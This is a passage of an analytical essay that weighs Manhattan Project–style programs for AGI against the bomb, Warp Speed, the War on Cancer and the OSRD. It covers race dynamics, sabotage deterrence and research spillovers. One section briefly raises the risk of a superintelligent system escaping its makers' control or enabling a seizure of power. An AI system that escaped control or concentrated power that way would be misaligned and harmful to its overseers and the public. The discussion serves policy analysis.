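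The table applies these conditions to four goals, along with Nelson's point about recognizing success. The entries are judgments, and some are debatable.

| Condition | Atomic bomb, 1942 | COVID-19 vaccine, 2020 | Cure for cancer, 1971 | AGI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer is also the user | Yes | Partly: the government bought doses, but people decided whether to take them | No | Only if a government keeps the system to itself |
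| Researchers know roughly how to get there | Yes | Mostly | No | Disputed |
| The work is large by nature | Yes | Yes, for trials and factories | For some parts | Yes, for computing power |
| Everyone can recognize success | Yes | Yes, from large trials | Slowly, one cancer at a time | No agreed test |

A government AGI project would pass the customer test better than a climate program would, at least if it built a military system, but today's AI companies sell to the public. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with a chief executive's power to release an AI model. She thinks both put too much responsibility on one person, but the harm from a model comes later, when some of its users misuse it, and Groves did not have to plan for millions of users.

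Other critics focus on the government's role. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings polar opposites, because the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* objects that the government owned the bomb and built it in a war Congress had declared, while the Genesis Mission has private partners and unsettled commercial terms. These are good objections to calling the government's current work a Manhattan Project. They are weaker against Aschenbrenner, who wants the government to take a larger role partly because it has so little control today. The government could gain ownership by contract, but building its own expertise would take much longer.

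### The OSRD as a partial reply

Critics can also quote Bush's 1945 warning about wartime methods, but it supports their case less than it seems to. His report does not say which methods would fail, and Gross and Sampat connect the warning to his fear that the government would micromanage science. Shortly after the war, he also called the OSRD a "richly suggestive guide for other undertakings", though he didn't say which ones.

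Gross and Sampat defend the OSRD as a better model than the Manhattan Project, and point out that the OSRD had reluctant users too. Its devices were often useful only after commanders changed how they fought. But a commander could order his troops to take atabrine, while nobody can order every household to replace its furnace. Gross and Sampat also accept that vested interests and the need for worldwide cooperation make climate change harder than anything the OSRD faced.

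They think the OSRD is most useful as a model for acute crises, in which losses grow quickly unless somebody contains the problem. A crisis also makes it easier to assemble money and allies, and everyone can expect the special arrangements to end. Clean energy needs steadier support. Mowery and colleagues report that the Energy Department's research spending fell from over $10 billion around 1980 to under $4 billion in the late 1990s (in 1992 dollars). They argue that such swings discourage private investment.

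### The War on Cancer

The War on Cancer also began with a comparison to the Manhattan Project, but people who want another Manhattan Project seldom mention it. In January 1971 President Nixon asked for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken men to the moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. Congress wanted cures, and it pressed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, to use more contracts that specified results and timetables.

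No general cure followed. The age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third. Better treatment and earlier detection contributed, but much of the decline came from people smoking less, which a research program cannot bring about by itself.

In 1971 scientists did not know how a normal cell becomes cancerous. Researchers showed only in 1976 that a cancer-causing gene carried by a virus had come from the genes of normal cells. Nobody could have written a contract with a timetable for that discovery, because nobody knew enough to describe it. The bomb project met the condition that the way forward should be fairly clear, but cancer research at the time did not.

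Advocates of central command could answer that nobody tried their method. Congress considered an independent cancer authority that would report directly to the White House, but left the work within the NIH. The overall death rate is also a harsh measure, since treatment for childhood leukemia and testicular cancer improved greatly in the 1970s. Even so, the War on Cancer's money, presidential support and popular goal were not enough.

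DARPA's Strategic Computing program also missed its main goal, and few people propose repeating it. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, suspects a bias beyond the tendency to remember successes: people tend to compare AI with stories that end reassuringly, such as a nuclear arms race that governments managed to control. That seems right about most advocates, but some people cite the nuclear arms race because it frightens them.

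### Racing an opponent who isn't there

Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, he argues that the United States twice entered a desperate race because of a threat that did not exist.

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. German chemists had discovered fission in 1938, and refugee scientists such as Szilard feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. But in June 1942 German leaders decided against a full-scale program. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. German physicists continued their research on a small scale. Groves took charge of the American project three months after the German decision, so nearly all of its spending came after Germany had effectively dropped out.

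The other was the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, an official study known as the Gaither Report warned that the Soviets were getting ahead in long-range missiles. According to Ellsberg, the Air Force and the CIA expected them to have several hundred by 1961 at the latest. In 1961 new intelligence found four, while the United States had about forty. By then the Americans had rushed to build missiles of their own. (DARPA came out of the same alarm about Sputnik, so a useful institution can have a panicky beginning.)

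Starting the bomb project was probably reasonable. The Americans knew little about the German program, and it would have been a catastrophe if Hitler had the only atomic bomb. Even a one-in-ten chance of that would have justified spending what the war cost in nine days. The scientists had much less reason to keep going once they learned that Germany had no bomb, but the project continued even after Germany surrendered. The missile gap is harder to excuse, even at the start, because the Army and Navy doubted the high estimates and policymakers gave those doubts little weight.

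Governments also underestimate their rivals. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, years before many American officials expected it to. And a country that holds back may not be believed. Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons. They signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

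A government considering a race for superintelligence should therefore first pay for good intelligence on whether China's government is making an all-out effort to get there before anyone else. Ordinary AI research in China is not enough to show this. Large unexplained purchases of chips would be evidence of such an effort, as would leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. A government that entered the race would also need to keep checking, and be willing to stop.

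### If the race is real

Good intelligence might show that China is racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing would still be a mistake. Its argument starts from two assumptions that advocates of racing make: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed country, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

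If so, an American project would threaten China's survival, and China would have reason to attack it before it was finished. The United States could avoid this danger in only three cases. China might not realize what was at stake, but that contradicts the assumption that governments understand the stakes. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or China might think it could win the race itself, in which case the United States might lose.

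Winning an AI race would also be dangerous. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and racing leaves them less time to prevent that. If they kept control, whoever ran the system could have enough power to end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Which dilemma they face depends on how much a country would gain by racing alone. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the United States.

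| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 1 |

Let *q* be the probability that China holds back. On average, holding back is worth 4q to the United States, and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Holding back is better when:

4q > 1 + 2q, so q > 1/2

With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it is more than 50 percent confident that China will. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, because victory would be safe and enormously valuable, racing would be worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. That is always more than the 4q that restraint is worth, so the United States should race however much it trusts China to hold back. People who agree about how likely China is to hold back may therefore still disagree about racing, because they disagree about how safe and valuable victory would be.

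The argument works only against people who expect AI to give a decisive advantage. If AI improves a country's armed forces gradually, rivals can keep up and have less reason to attack, but the country also has less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race for superintelligence from the ordinary pursuit of a technological lead, so their argument does not count against most of the Genesis Mission's projects.

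Their proposed solution is less convincing. They want an agreement that inspectors can check, and they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But companies use the same kinds of chips to train their most advanced models and to serve paying customers, so inspectors could count the chips and still not know how the chips were being used.

### Sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also worry about rivals' reactions, but they would rely on deterrence. They think a state that made an open bid for AI dominance would face sabotage, from secret interference with its training runs to missile strikes on its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep deterrence stable,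 they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this depends heavily on security being neither too weak nor too strong. Security would have to keep terrorists from stealing an AI system while still letting foreign governments watch the project and, if necessary, damage it. That is possible while training requires many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, but it may not last. The secure national site that Aschenbrenner wants would make theft harder, but it could also leave China less sure of what was happening there.

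History gives this argument some support. Norwegian commandos and Allied bombers attacked a plant in Norway in 1943 to keep heavy water from Germany's nuclear program, but the countries were already at war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. These cases suggest that governments consider preventive attacks but are more willing to carry them out in wartime or against a weaker country.

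Besides provoking an attack, a race could lead to war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to become a war.

### Programs for protection

Most protective programs would give a rival little reason to sabotage them. Operation Warp Speed did not threaten any country's survival, and other countries could use the same vaccines. But a defensive technology can still alarm people. Hendrycks and colleagues list a perfect missile shield among possible AI "superweapons", because a country that had one could attack others without fear of retaliation.

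Some biological defenses could raise a similar suspicion. A country that secretly vaccinated its soldiers against an engineered virus would be safer if someone else released the virus, but also freer to use it. Publishing the research and sharing the vaccine would remove much of that worry, but the country would give up any military advantage.

Getting people to use the results is still a problem, because a vaccine protects few people if most refuse it. Repairing open-source software is probably the easiest case to defend against both complaints, if the government also pays to install the repairs. The code is public and Chinese companies run much of it too, so a repair can make both American and Chinese hospitals harder to hack.

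## Did central direction produce the speed?

The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed both moved quickly under strong central direction. They also had plenty of money, built on earlier discoveries, and took place in an emergency, when companies sign unusual contracts and officials forgive waste. Any of these could explain the speed. A government that wants faster research today can appoint a director and, up to a point, supply money, but it can't produce the necessary earlier discoveries on demand and shouldn't want an emergency.

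Central direction, money and wartime urgency tend to arrive together, so it is hard to separate their effects on speed. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999) describes a bomb program that began with little money and no deadline, but by the spring of 1942 had a definite goal and ample funds and was short of time. That change could be used to credit the direction, the money or the war.

### Five national programs

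Five countries worked on an atomic bomb during the war, and only the United States finished one. The table draws mostly on Ord, but the last column is a judgment.

| Country | Government support | What held it back | Could better direction have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from 1939, major from September 1942 | Doubts about whether a bomb was practical | Yes, perhaps by most of a year |
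| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Too little spare industry in wartime | Not much, because it needed a partner with factories |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | Errors about reactors, loss of scientists, no decision to expand | Partly |
| Soviet Union | Official program from 1939, but low priority after the German invasion of 1941 | An error about reactors, little uranium, the invasion | Partly |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941, with about 100 researchers | Little uranium, wartime shortages | Very little |

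An emergency was clearly not enough to produce speed. The Soviet Union was fighting for its survival in 1943, so it could spare only about 50 people for the bomb. The United States, by contrast, was at peace until December 1941 and had an ocean on either side.

Money was not enough either. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could have afforded a large nuclear program. But about half of the German nuclear physicists whose work had been cited before 1933 left the country, and some later worked for Britain and the United States.

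### The slow American start

Briggs's uranium committee first met in October 1939. Four months later it gave Columbia University $6,000 for experiments on chain reactions, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. The NDRC took charge of the money in June 1940, so the committee did not control all of the roughly $15 million that the United States had spent by September 1942. In December 1941 Bush put the work under his direct supervision. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the program gave the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 for a single method of separating uranium.

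The program had central direction for much of the slow period. Bush had the authority and access to the President, but he was not convinced that a bomb would be ready in time for the war. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), Conant had wanted the project "put in wraps for the duration of the war". Ord counts Bush and Briggs among the people who held the program back.

Their scientific advisers had given them little reason to hurry. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Arthur Compton expected no bomb before 1945, which proved about right. In a second report in July, the panel could not promise any immediate applications.

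A few days later Bush received a draft from Britain's MAUD Committee, which had been studying whether a bomb was feasible. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, that an existing airplane could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Compton's panel had discussed a bomb only in connection with slow neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily, but a bomb that relied on them would heat up and fly apart before much of the uranium had reacted. The British bomb would use fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235.

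Ord says the Americans did not consider that approach for two years. But according to Gosling, American physicists knew that a bomb would need fast neutrons and lacked the enriched uranium to test whether uranium-235 would work. The British had none either, but Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated on paper in early 1940 how much a bomb would need. An American director could have asked for the same calculation. Instead, the NDRC barred foreign-born scientists from the uranium committee that year, although Fermi and Szilard, both foreign-born, were doing some of its most important research.

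Briggs's decision to lock the British report in his safe probably caused less delay than the story suggests, since Bush had his own copy of a draft in July and took the matter to Roosevelt in October. The Americans had been in touch with the MAUD Committee since the fall of 1940, and they might have gained most of a year if they had taken its work seriously from the beginning.

The British also made the job look cheaper than it was. They estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. Compton's panel, reporting again in November 1941, estimated that separation would cost $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt might have hesitated if he had known the real cost.

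The directors did speed up the bomb once they believed in it. In January 1942 officials estimated when each production method would deliver, but the estimates were "no more than guesses", according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. The proposal that May to build pilot plants for every method needed someone with the authority to accept it and enough money to pay for the methods that would fail.

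### Two errors about reactors

Germany and the Soviet Union both made mistakes about reactors that were cheap to correct but set them back by years.

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Graphite and heavy water both work. German scientists measured graphite's performance incorrectly, perhaps because their sample was impure, and ruled it out. They then depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies attacked. British scientists had made the same mistake about graphite, but the Americans corrected them. Soviet physicists got the measurement right and published it in an American journal in 1940, but the Germans seem not to have noticed.

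The Soviet error was to consider only the obvious reactor design, which mixes the uranium evenly with the moderator. Soviet physicists correctly worked out in 1940 that this design would need enriched uranium. Uranium-238 tends to absorb neutrons that have only partly slowed down, so it is better to place the uranium in separate lumps and let the neutrons slow down in the graphite between them. Fermi and Szilard had each seen the problem with an even mixture in July 1939, and Szilard found the best arrangement, a lattice of uranium spheres, within days.

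Soviet physicists corrected the mistake only in 1943, when spies reported that American and British reactors would use natural uranium. They then found the lattice almost immediately. The error lasted about three years but probably delayed the program by less, since the German invasion had pushed the work aside for much of that period. The Germans mostly used layers of uranium and did not try a lattice until February 1945. That design brought them close to a chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

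A good director could have prevented both errors by asking a second team to repeat the graphite measurement, or by asking which assumption had ruled out natural uranium. That would have taken much less power than Groves had. Rival laboratories that check one another's published results can also catch such mistakes without a director. The errors are therefore stronger evidence for independent checking than for central command.

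A single commander can also make a mistake that causes a long delay. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, a physicist who worked for Edward Teller recalls Teller saying that a bad decision by Groves in 1942 about how to separate uranium delayed the end of the war by about a year. This is a secondhand memory of a lunchtime conversation, so it deserves limited weight.

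Germany's biggest failure of direction came in 1942. That April, its physicists showed that their experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did the same. This was good evidence that a self-sustaining reaction was possible, but they did not use it to ask for a much larger program. Wellerstein (2013) argues in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that Germany's failure to move from laboratory work to industrial production mattered far more than whether Werner Heisenberg, its best-known physicist, fully understood chain reactions. A determined advocate might have won the program more money, but he would still have needed the scientists who had left.

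### Moderna's 342 days

The COVID-19 vaccines seem a clearer case of fast discovery. Moderna had a design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The table divides the time from publication to authorization into stages. The early dates come from Gigafact, a fact-checking publisher, and the authorization date comes from Moderna (2020).

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of the time |
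|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | January 11 to January 13 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making the first batch | January 13 to February 7 | 25 | 7.3% |
| Testing and shipping the batch | February 7 to February 24 | 17 | 5.0% |
| Preparing the first human trial | February 24 to March 16 | 21 | 6.1% |
| Human trials and FDA review | March 16 to December 18 | 277 | 81.0% |
| **Total** | | **342** | **100%** |

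Warp Speed cannot explain the first 65 days, because it began about two months after the first volunteer received a dose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, paid for the first batch, according to the clinical research company PPD. A federal institute helped develop the vaccine and ran the first trial. So the government was already involved, but no single program was managing the national effort.

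Warp Speed could have shortened the last stage, since it paid for large trials and accepted the financial risk of overlapping them. The severity of the American epidemic probably also brought the results forward, regardless of how the program was managed. A vaccine trial compares how many people fall ill with and without the vaccine, so results come sooner when the disease is common.

Pfizer worked without close government management, and its vaccine won authorization a week before Moderna's, so a large company evidently did not need such management. But the government had promised to buy Pfizer's doses, so the comparison does not show how fast the company would have moved without any help.

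### The work before the two days

Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because earlier researchers had already answered the hard questions. In 1990 researchers showed that mice injected with mRNA make the protein it encodes. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found that a chemical change to mRNA made it much less likely to set off a harmful immune reaction. Research on the virus behind the 2002 SARS outbreak, a relative of the one that causes COVID-19, had also suggested that its spike protein was a good vaccine target, as *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* notes.

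Moderna began testing mRNA vaccines on people in December 2015. The company says it had enrolled more than 2,000 healthy volunteers in nine trials by the time the Covid-19 pandemic began. Flagship Pioneering's *Moderna Timeline* shows that in 2019 the company published early results for vaccines against two influenza strains that might cause a pandemic.

The 342 days come to about 0.94 years. If the clock starts with Moderna's first trial, five years before authorization, they are 19 percent of the total:

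0.94 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.19

If it starts with the mice in 1990, they are about 3 percent:

0.94 ÷ 31 ≈ 0.03

Counted this way, nearly all of the time went to the discoveries rather than the trials. These percentages do not measure effort, because few of the earlier researchers were thinking about a coronavirus, and their work had other uses. But if that research had not existed in 2020, no amount of money could have made up for the missing decades of work.

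The bomb depended on earlier science in the same way. Fermi's team split uranium in 1934 without realizing it, and four years passed before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified what was happening. Even with unlimited money, a general could not have run a Manhattan Project in 1937, because nobody would have known what to build.

### What faster research would have saved

Ord's distinction between "insight" and "grind" helps explain what a director can speed up. Szilard's lattice was an insight that took one very good physicist a few days, and a thousand ordinary workers could not have replaced him. Running the uranium plants was mostly grind, which Groves could increase by hiring more people and buying more equipment. Many tasks need both. Implosion, for example, began with an idea, but scientists then had to test a great many explosive charges.

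Scientific work was about 8 percent of the bomb's cost. If research had been ten times cheaper, the project would have saved nine tenths of that:

0.08 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.072

That is about 7 percent of the total, or roughly $130 million. Even free research would have saved only 8 percent.

The 8 percent figure is reasonably solid. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $74.1 million for Los Alamos and $69.7 million for other research and development, which together make up 7.6 percent of the $1.89 billion total. Wellerstein's breakdown puts $100.5 million of that combined $143.8 million under "plant", which probably means buildings and other start-up costs. That leaves about $43 million, or 2.3 percent of the total, for the day-to-day cost of research.

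The same kind of calculation applies to the vaccine's 342 days. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved 2 days, and halving the final stage would have saved about 138. A director who wanted the vaccine sooner should therefore have worked on trials and factories, as Warp Speed's leaders mostly did.

These calculations are correct but easy to misread, because they hold everything else fixed. The scientists' share of a project's cost does not show what would have happened without them. Ord cites an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on the bomb. They were no more than 2 percent of the roughly 500,000 people who took part. Yet he thinks the implosion bomb would probably have come too late without three of them: John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. In that case, there would have been no working bomb that could use the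 plutonium from Hanford, which took a fifth of the budget.

Groves could not solve this by raising salaries, because the wartime supply of first-rate physicists was nearly fixed. The price of something scarce and irreplaceable can be a poor guide to how much depends on it.

A good idea can also reduce the cost of the grind. The three uranium separation plants took about 53 percent of the money. Suppose that somebody had found the postwar centrifuge design in time, and that it had cut the cost of separation by half, a cautious assumption for a method about 50 times more efficient. The saving would have been:

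0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.27

That is more than three times what the project spent on science. One more insight could have changed the whole budget, whereas making the same research cheaper would have had little effect. Similarly, designing the vaccine faster would have saved two days at most, but a design built on the wrong protein could have wasted months of trials.

### Evidence that would isolate direction

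Comparing the five bomb programs cannot show whether central direction produced the speed. Even if direction, money, earlier science and emergency conditions were each simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and there are only five programs to compare. Some of the programs also learned from one another through alliance or espionage, so they are not independent cases.

Dates are more informative. Roosevelt told Bush to go ahead in October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, so America's entry into the war cannot have caused that decision. Historians could also compare dates for individual tasks. If a supplier took ten weeks to deliver a part, then three weeks to deliver the same part under a priority order, the order probably sped up delivery. But if the laboratory then waited two months for a physicist to solve another problem, the faster delivery did not help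 finish the bomb any sooner.

Reviewers in the OSRD's medical branch graded proposals, so economists could estimate the effect of money by comparing projects that barely received funding with those that just missed it. Both groups worked during the same war and with the same scientific knowledge. But the funded projects also got the OSRD's coordination, so this comparison would not separate the effect of central direction from the effect of money.

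The Energy Department could run a cleaner test with its current Genesis program. It could give a few hundred comparable projects the same funding and randomly assign half of them a manager with the power to redirect, combine or end them. Researchers would then compare how long the two groups took to reach milestones set in advance, counting the projects that managers ended as well as those that finished. A consistent gap would be hard to attribute to money, earlier science or an emergency, because those would be the same for both groups. The result would apply only to ordinary research projects, though, because a single large project like Oak Ridge can't be randomly divided between two kinds of management.

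## Did the results stay with the chosen goal?

The OSRD supported research on DDT, an insecticide that protected soldiers from typhus and malaria by killing the lice and mosquitoes that spread them. After the war, farmers sprayed it on their crops. It was cheap and it worked, but it also built up in birds of prey and thinned their eggshells. The United States banned nearly all uses in 1972.

*Dual-use spillover* means results of a program that prove useful outside its goal, for benefit or harm. Harmful spillover can come from civilian uses as well as military ones. DDT, for example, worked well for its wartime purpose but caused damage in a civilian use.

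Results spread beyond a program in at least five ways, and each can bring benefit or harm. Some examples below come from the four programs, and others come from similar later work.

| Channel | A benefit | A harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Radar researchers took their skills into the postwar electronics industry | A. Q. Khan learned about centrifuges at a Dutch company working on reactor fuel, then led Pakistan's enrichment of uranium for weapons |
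| Tools | Pfizer used what it had learned from making penicillin to develop other antibiotics | Criminals break into networks with software made for testing defenses |
| Published knowledge | Wartime studies of steroids and blood proteins opened new fields of medicine | Attackers study a published software repair to find the flaw it fixes |
| Infrastructure | From 1946 a reactor at Oak Ridge made radioactive isotopes for hospitals | A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs |
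| Proof that something is possible | Two authorized vaccines showed that mRNA could work in people on a large scale | After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work |

### The places and technologies the OSRD paid for

Most research on spillover measures benefits, or at least activity that economists expect to be beneficial. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied how long the effects of the OSRD's spending lasted. They grouped patents into clusters by county and type of technology, calculated what share of each cluster's 1940s patents the OSRD had funded, and compared patenting across clusters from 1930 to 1970. Clusters with high and low shares had followed similar trends before the war, so the OSRD probably did not just pick places where patenting was already growing faster.

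After the war the clusters diverged. A cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had about 20 percent more patents by 1960, relative to prewar levels, and 30 percent more by 1970. By then the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the radar laboratory, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back, and by 1960 they were at ten times the prewar level.

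Very little of this growth came from people following up on OSRD inventions. Neither patents that cited OSRD patents nor patents by the OSRD's own contractors explain it. The effect was also about as strong in clusters that got little government research money after the war. New companies apparently started up and others moved in to be near skilled workers, suppliers and one another. The radar laboratory left behind technical knowledge, trained people and factories that could make the equipment. Gross and Sampat stress that it also left behind a dependable customer in the military.

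Some of the gain may have come from inventive work moving between clusters, though. The working paper behind the article, Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-Started* (2020), found that patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding. It also found that the whole effect came from counties that were already in the top 5 percent for patents in the 1930s, so a government that builds a laboratory in a place with no research should not expect growth like Middlesex's.

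Gross and Sampat tested whether the United States as a whole had gained by comparing it with Britain and France. Patenting in the technologies the OSRD had funded most heavily rose over 50 percent more in the United States. The comparison is between funded and unfunded technologies within each country, so war damage in Europe would affect the result only if it had been especially bad for fields like electronics. Patent counts also don't show whether the inventions did any good.

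### Wartime medicine

The OSRD spent about 5 percent of its money on medical research, roughly $400 million in 2024 dollars. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) used the National Library of Medicine's subject index to match the OSRD's 590 medical contracts to 5.5 million scientific papers published between 1930 and 1970. They then compared subjects that had wartime contracts with subjects that had none.

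The effect was largest in subjects that few people had studied before the war. These still had 50 to 100 percent more papers a year in 1970 than before the war. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*, a summary of the study, puts the lasting increase at about 60 percent for new subjects and just below 20 percent for established ones. The war probably caused little of the second increase, because the estimates are relative to 1930, and the established subjects were already growing before the war and were back at their 1940 level by 1970.

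The medical program was meant to produce treatments, but in the newer subjects it seems to have increased basic research by 40 to 50 percent and clinical research by 25 to 30 percent. The exact percentages depend on how one sorts the journals. Researchers trying to solve a practical problem often had to fill gaps in basic knowledge first. This is some evidence against Bush's view that applications flow from basic science and not the other way around.

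Companies changed too. Before the war Pfizer mainly made citric acid, by fermentation. The penicillin program recruited it for its skill in fermentation, and afterward it became a drug company. Types of drugs the program had worked on also produced significantly more new medicines in the 1950s and 1960s.

Gross and Sampat tested whether any big war would have drawn scientists to military medicine by looking at the medical problems of the First World War, when the government had no comparable program. They found little sign of a similar effect. They also found that postwar NIH funding did not explain their results. The First World War comparison is useful but not decisive, since medicine in 1918 had much less to build on.

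### Do missions spill over more than other spending?

These studies compare wartime research with no wartime research. An advocate of missions needs to show that a mission produces more spillover than the same money spent another way, which is harder.

Defense research could reduce useful work elsewhere by drawing away engineers whom companies need. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tested this with data on 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and on French companies from 1980 to 2015. Governments may fund industries that are about to grow anyway, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The paper therefore used changes in national defense budgets, such as the American increase after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which have little to do with any industry's prospects but affect aerospace far more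 than textiles.

When government research spending in an industry rose by 10 percent, companies in that industry increased their own research spending by 5 to 6 percent. In American aerospace, about $3.0 billion of defense research in 2002 led to about $1.9 billion of extra private research. The effect also crossed borders, so more US government research on chemicals, for example, would raise private research in the German chemical industry. This benefits the world but can work against a government trying to keep a lead over a rival.

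The gains in productivity were small. US defense research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, which added about 0.005 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. Moretti and colleagues warn that defense research may not be the most efficient way to encourage innovation, and they did not compare it with other public research.

*Moonshot*, Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley's study of the space race, comes closer to a direct test. It uses the rivalry with the Soviet Union to identify places that received research money for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Manufacturing in space-related industries grew faster there. Gross and Sampat cite an early version for its large multiplier (the extra output from each dollar spent), but the published version concludes that the effects were about as large as those of other government spending. The study measures manufacturing, so it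 would miss much of the value of weather satellites, for instance. Still, nobody has shown that missions have unusually large spillovers, so an advocate should justify a mission mainly by its goal.

### Reactors, networks and vaccines

**Nuclear reactors** produce heat and plutonium at the same time. At Hanford, Groves's engineers wanted the plutonium and discharged the heat into the Columbia River. In the 1950s other engineers used reactor heat to drive submarines and then to make electricity, and Britain's Calder Hall station, which opened in 1956, made electricity and plutonium for weapons. Reactors supplied for peaceful use could also serve military purposes. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

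Enriched uranium has the same problem. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Power reactors typically need uranium that is about 4 percent uranium-235, and weapons use about 90 percent. If an enrichment plant loses none of the 7 atoms, the number left at each stage is:

7 ÷ 0.04 = 175 atoms

7 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 8 atoms

The plant removes 825 atoms to make reactor fuel and only about 167 more to make bomb material, so most of the work is the same whichever one the owner intends to make.

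**DARPA's network** started in 1969 to let researchers use one another's computers. The researchers mostly trusted each other, and security was not a priority. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself across the network and disabled thousands of machines. In response, DARPA funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the defense against such incidents. The Internet and the targets on it have since become far more valuable.

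**Satellite navigation** began with Sputnik. In 1957 physicists at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which had grown out of the OSRD's work on fuzes, calculated the satellite's orbit from the changing frequency of its radio signal. A colleague saw that the method would also work in reverse, so someone who knew a satellite's orbit could find their own position. DARPA helped pay for Transit, which missile submarines used to find their position, and the military later built GPS. GPS now guides ambulances and farm machinery, but it can also guide an enemy's drones. DARPA deserves only part of the credit or blame, because the Navy and the Air Force did much of the work.

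Companies were working on **mRNA vaccines** for cancer before the pandemic, so the COVID-19 vaccines did not exactly lead to them. BioNTech's founders set up the company in 2008 to treat cancer, and Moderna and Merck began their main early trial of a melanoma vaccine in 2019. All 157 patients in the trial received a standard immunotherapy drug after surgery, and about two thirds also got an mRNA vaccine designed for the mutations in their own tumor. In January 2026 the companies reported that after five years, the vaccine group's risk of recurrence or death was 49 percent lower. The result is impressive, but the trial was small, and the companies set up another with more than 1,000 patients to test the vaccine properly.

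Warp Speed contributed to this indirectly, by helping to produce vaccine revenue, manufacturing experience and safety data from very large numbers of people. But the government canceled a group of mRNA vaccine projects in 2025.

The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 may also have had an unplanned benefit for cancer patients. In 2025 researchers at MD Anderson Cancer Center and the University of Florida reported that patients with advanced lung cancer who received one within 100 days of starting immunotherapy lived for a median of about 37 months, compared with 21 months for unvaccinated patients. The vaccinated patients may have been healthier or had better care, so only a randomized trial can show whether the vaccine helped.

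### Does protective research stay protective?

Differential technological development depends on being able to speed up protection more than attack. Radar and reactors are poor tests of this because their military sponsors wanted to win a war. Computer security is a better test because its researchers often aim only to defend.

When a software company publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues showed that a computer could do part of this automatically. They produced working attacks from the patches for five Microsoft programs, often within minutes. Publishing a patch therefore put anyone who had not yet installed it in more danger than before.

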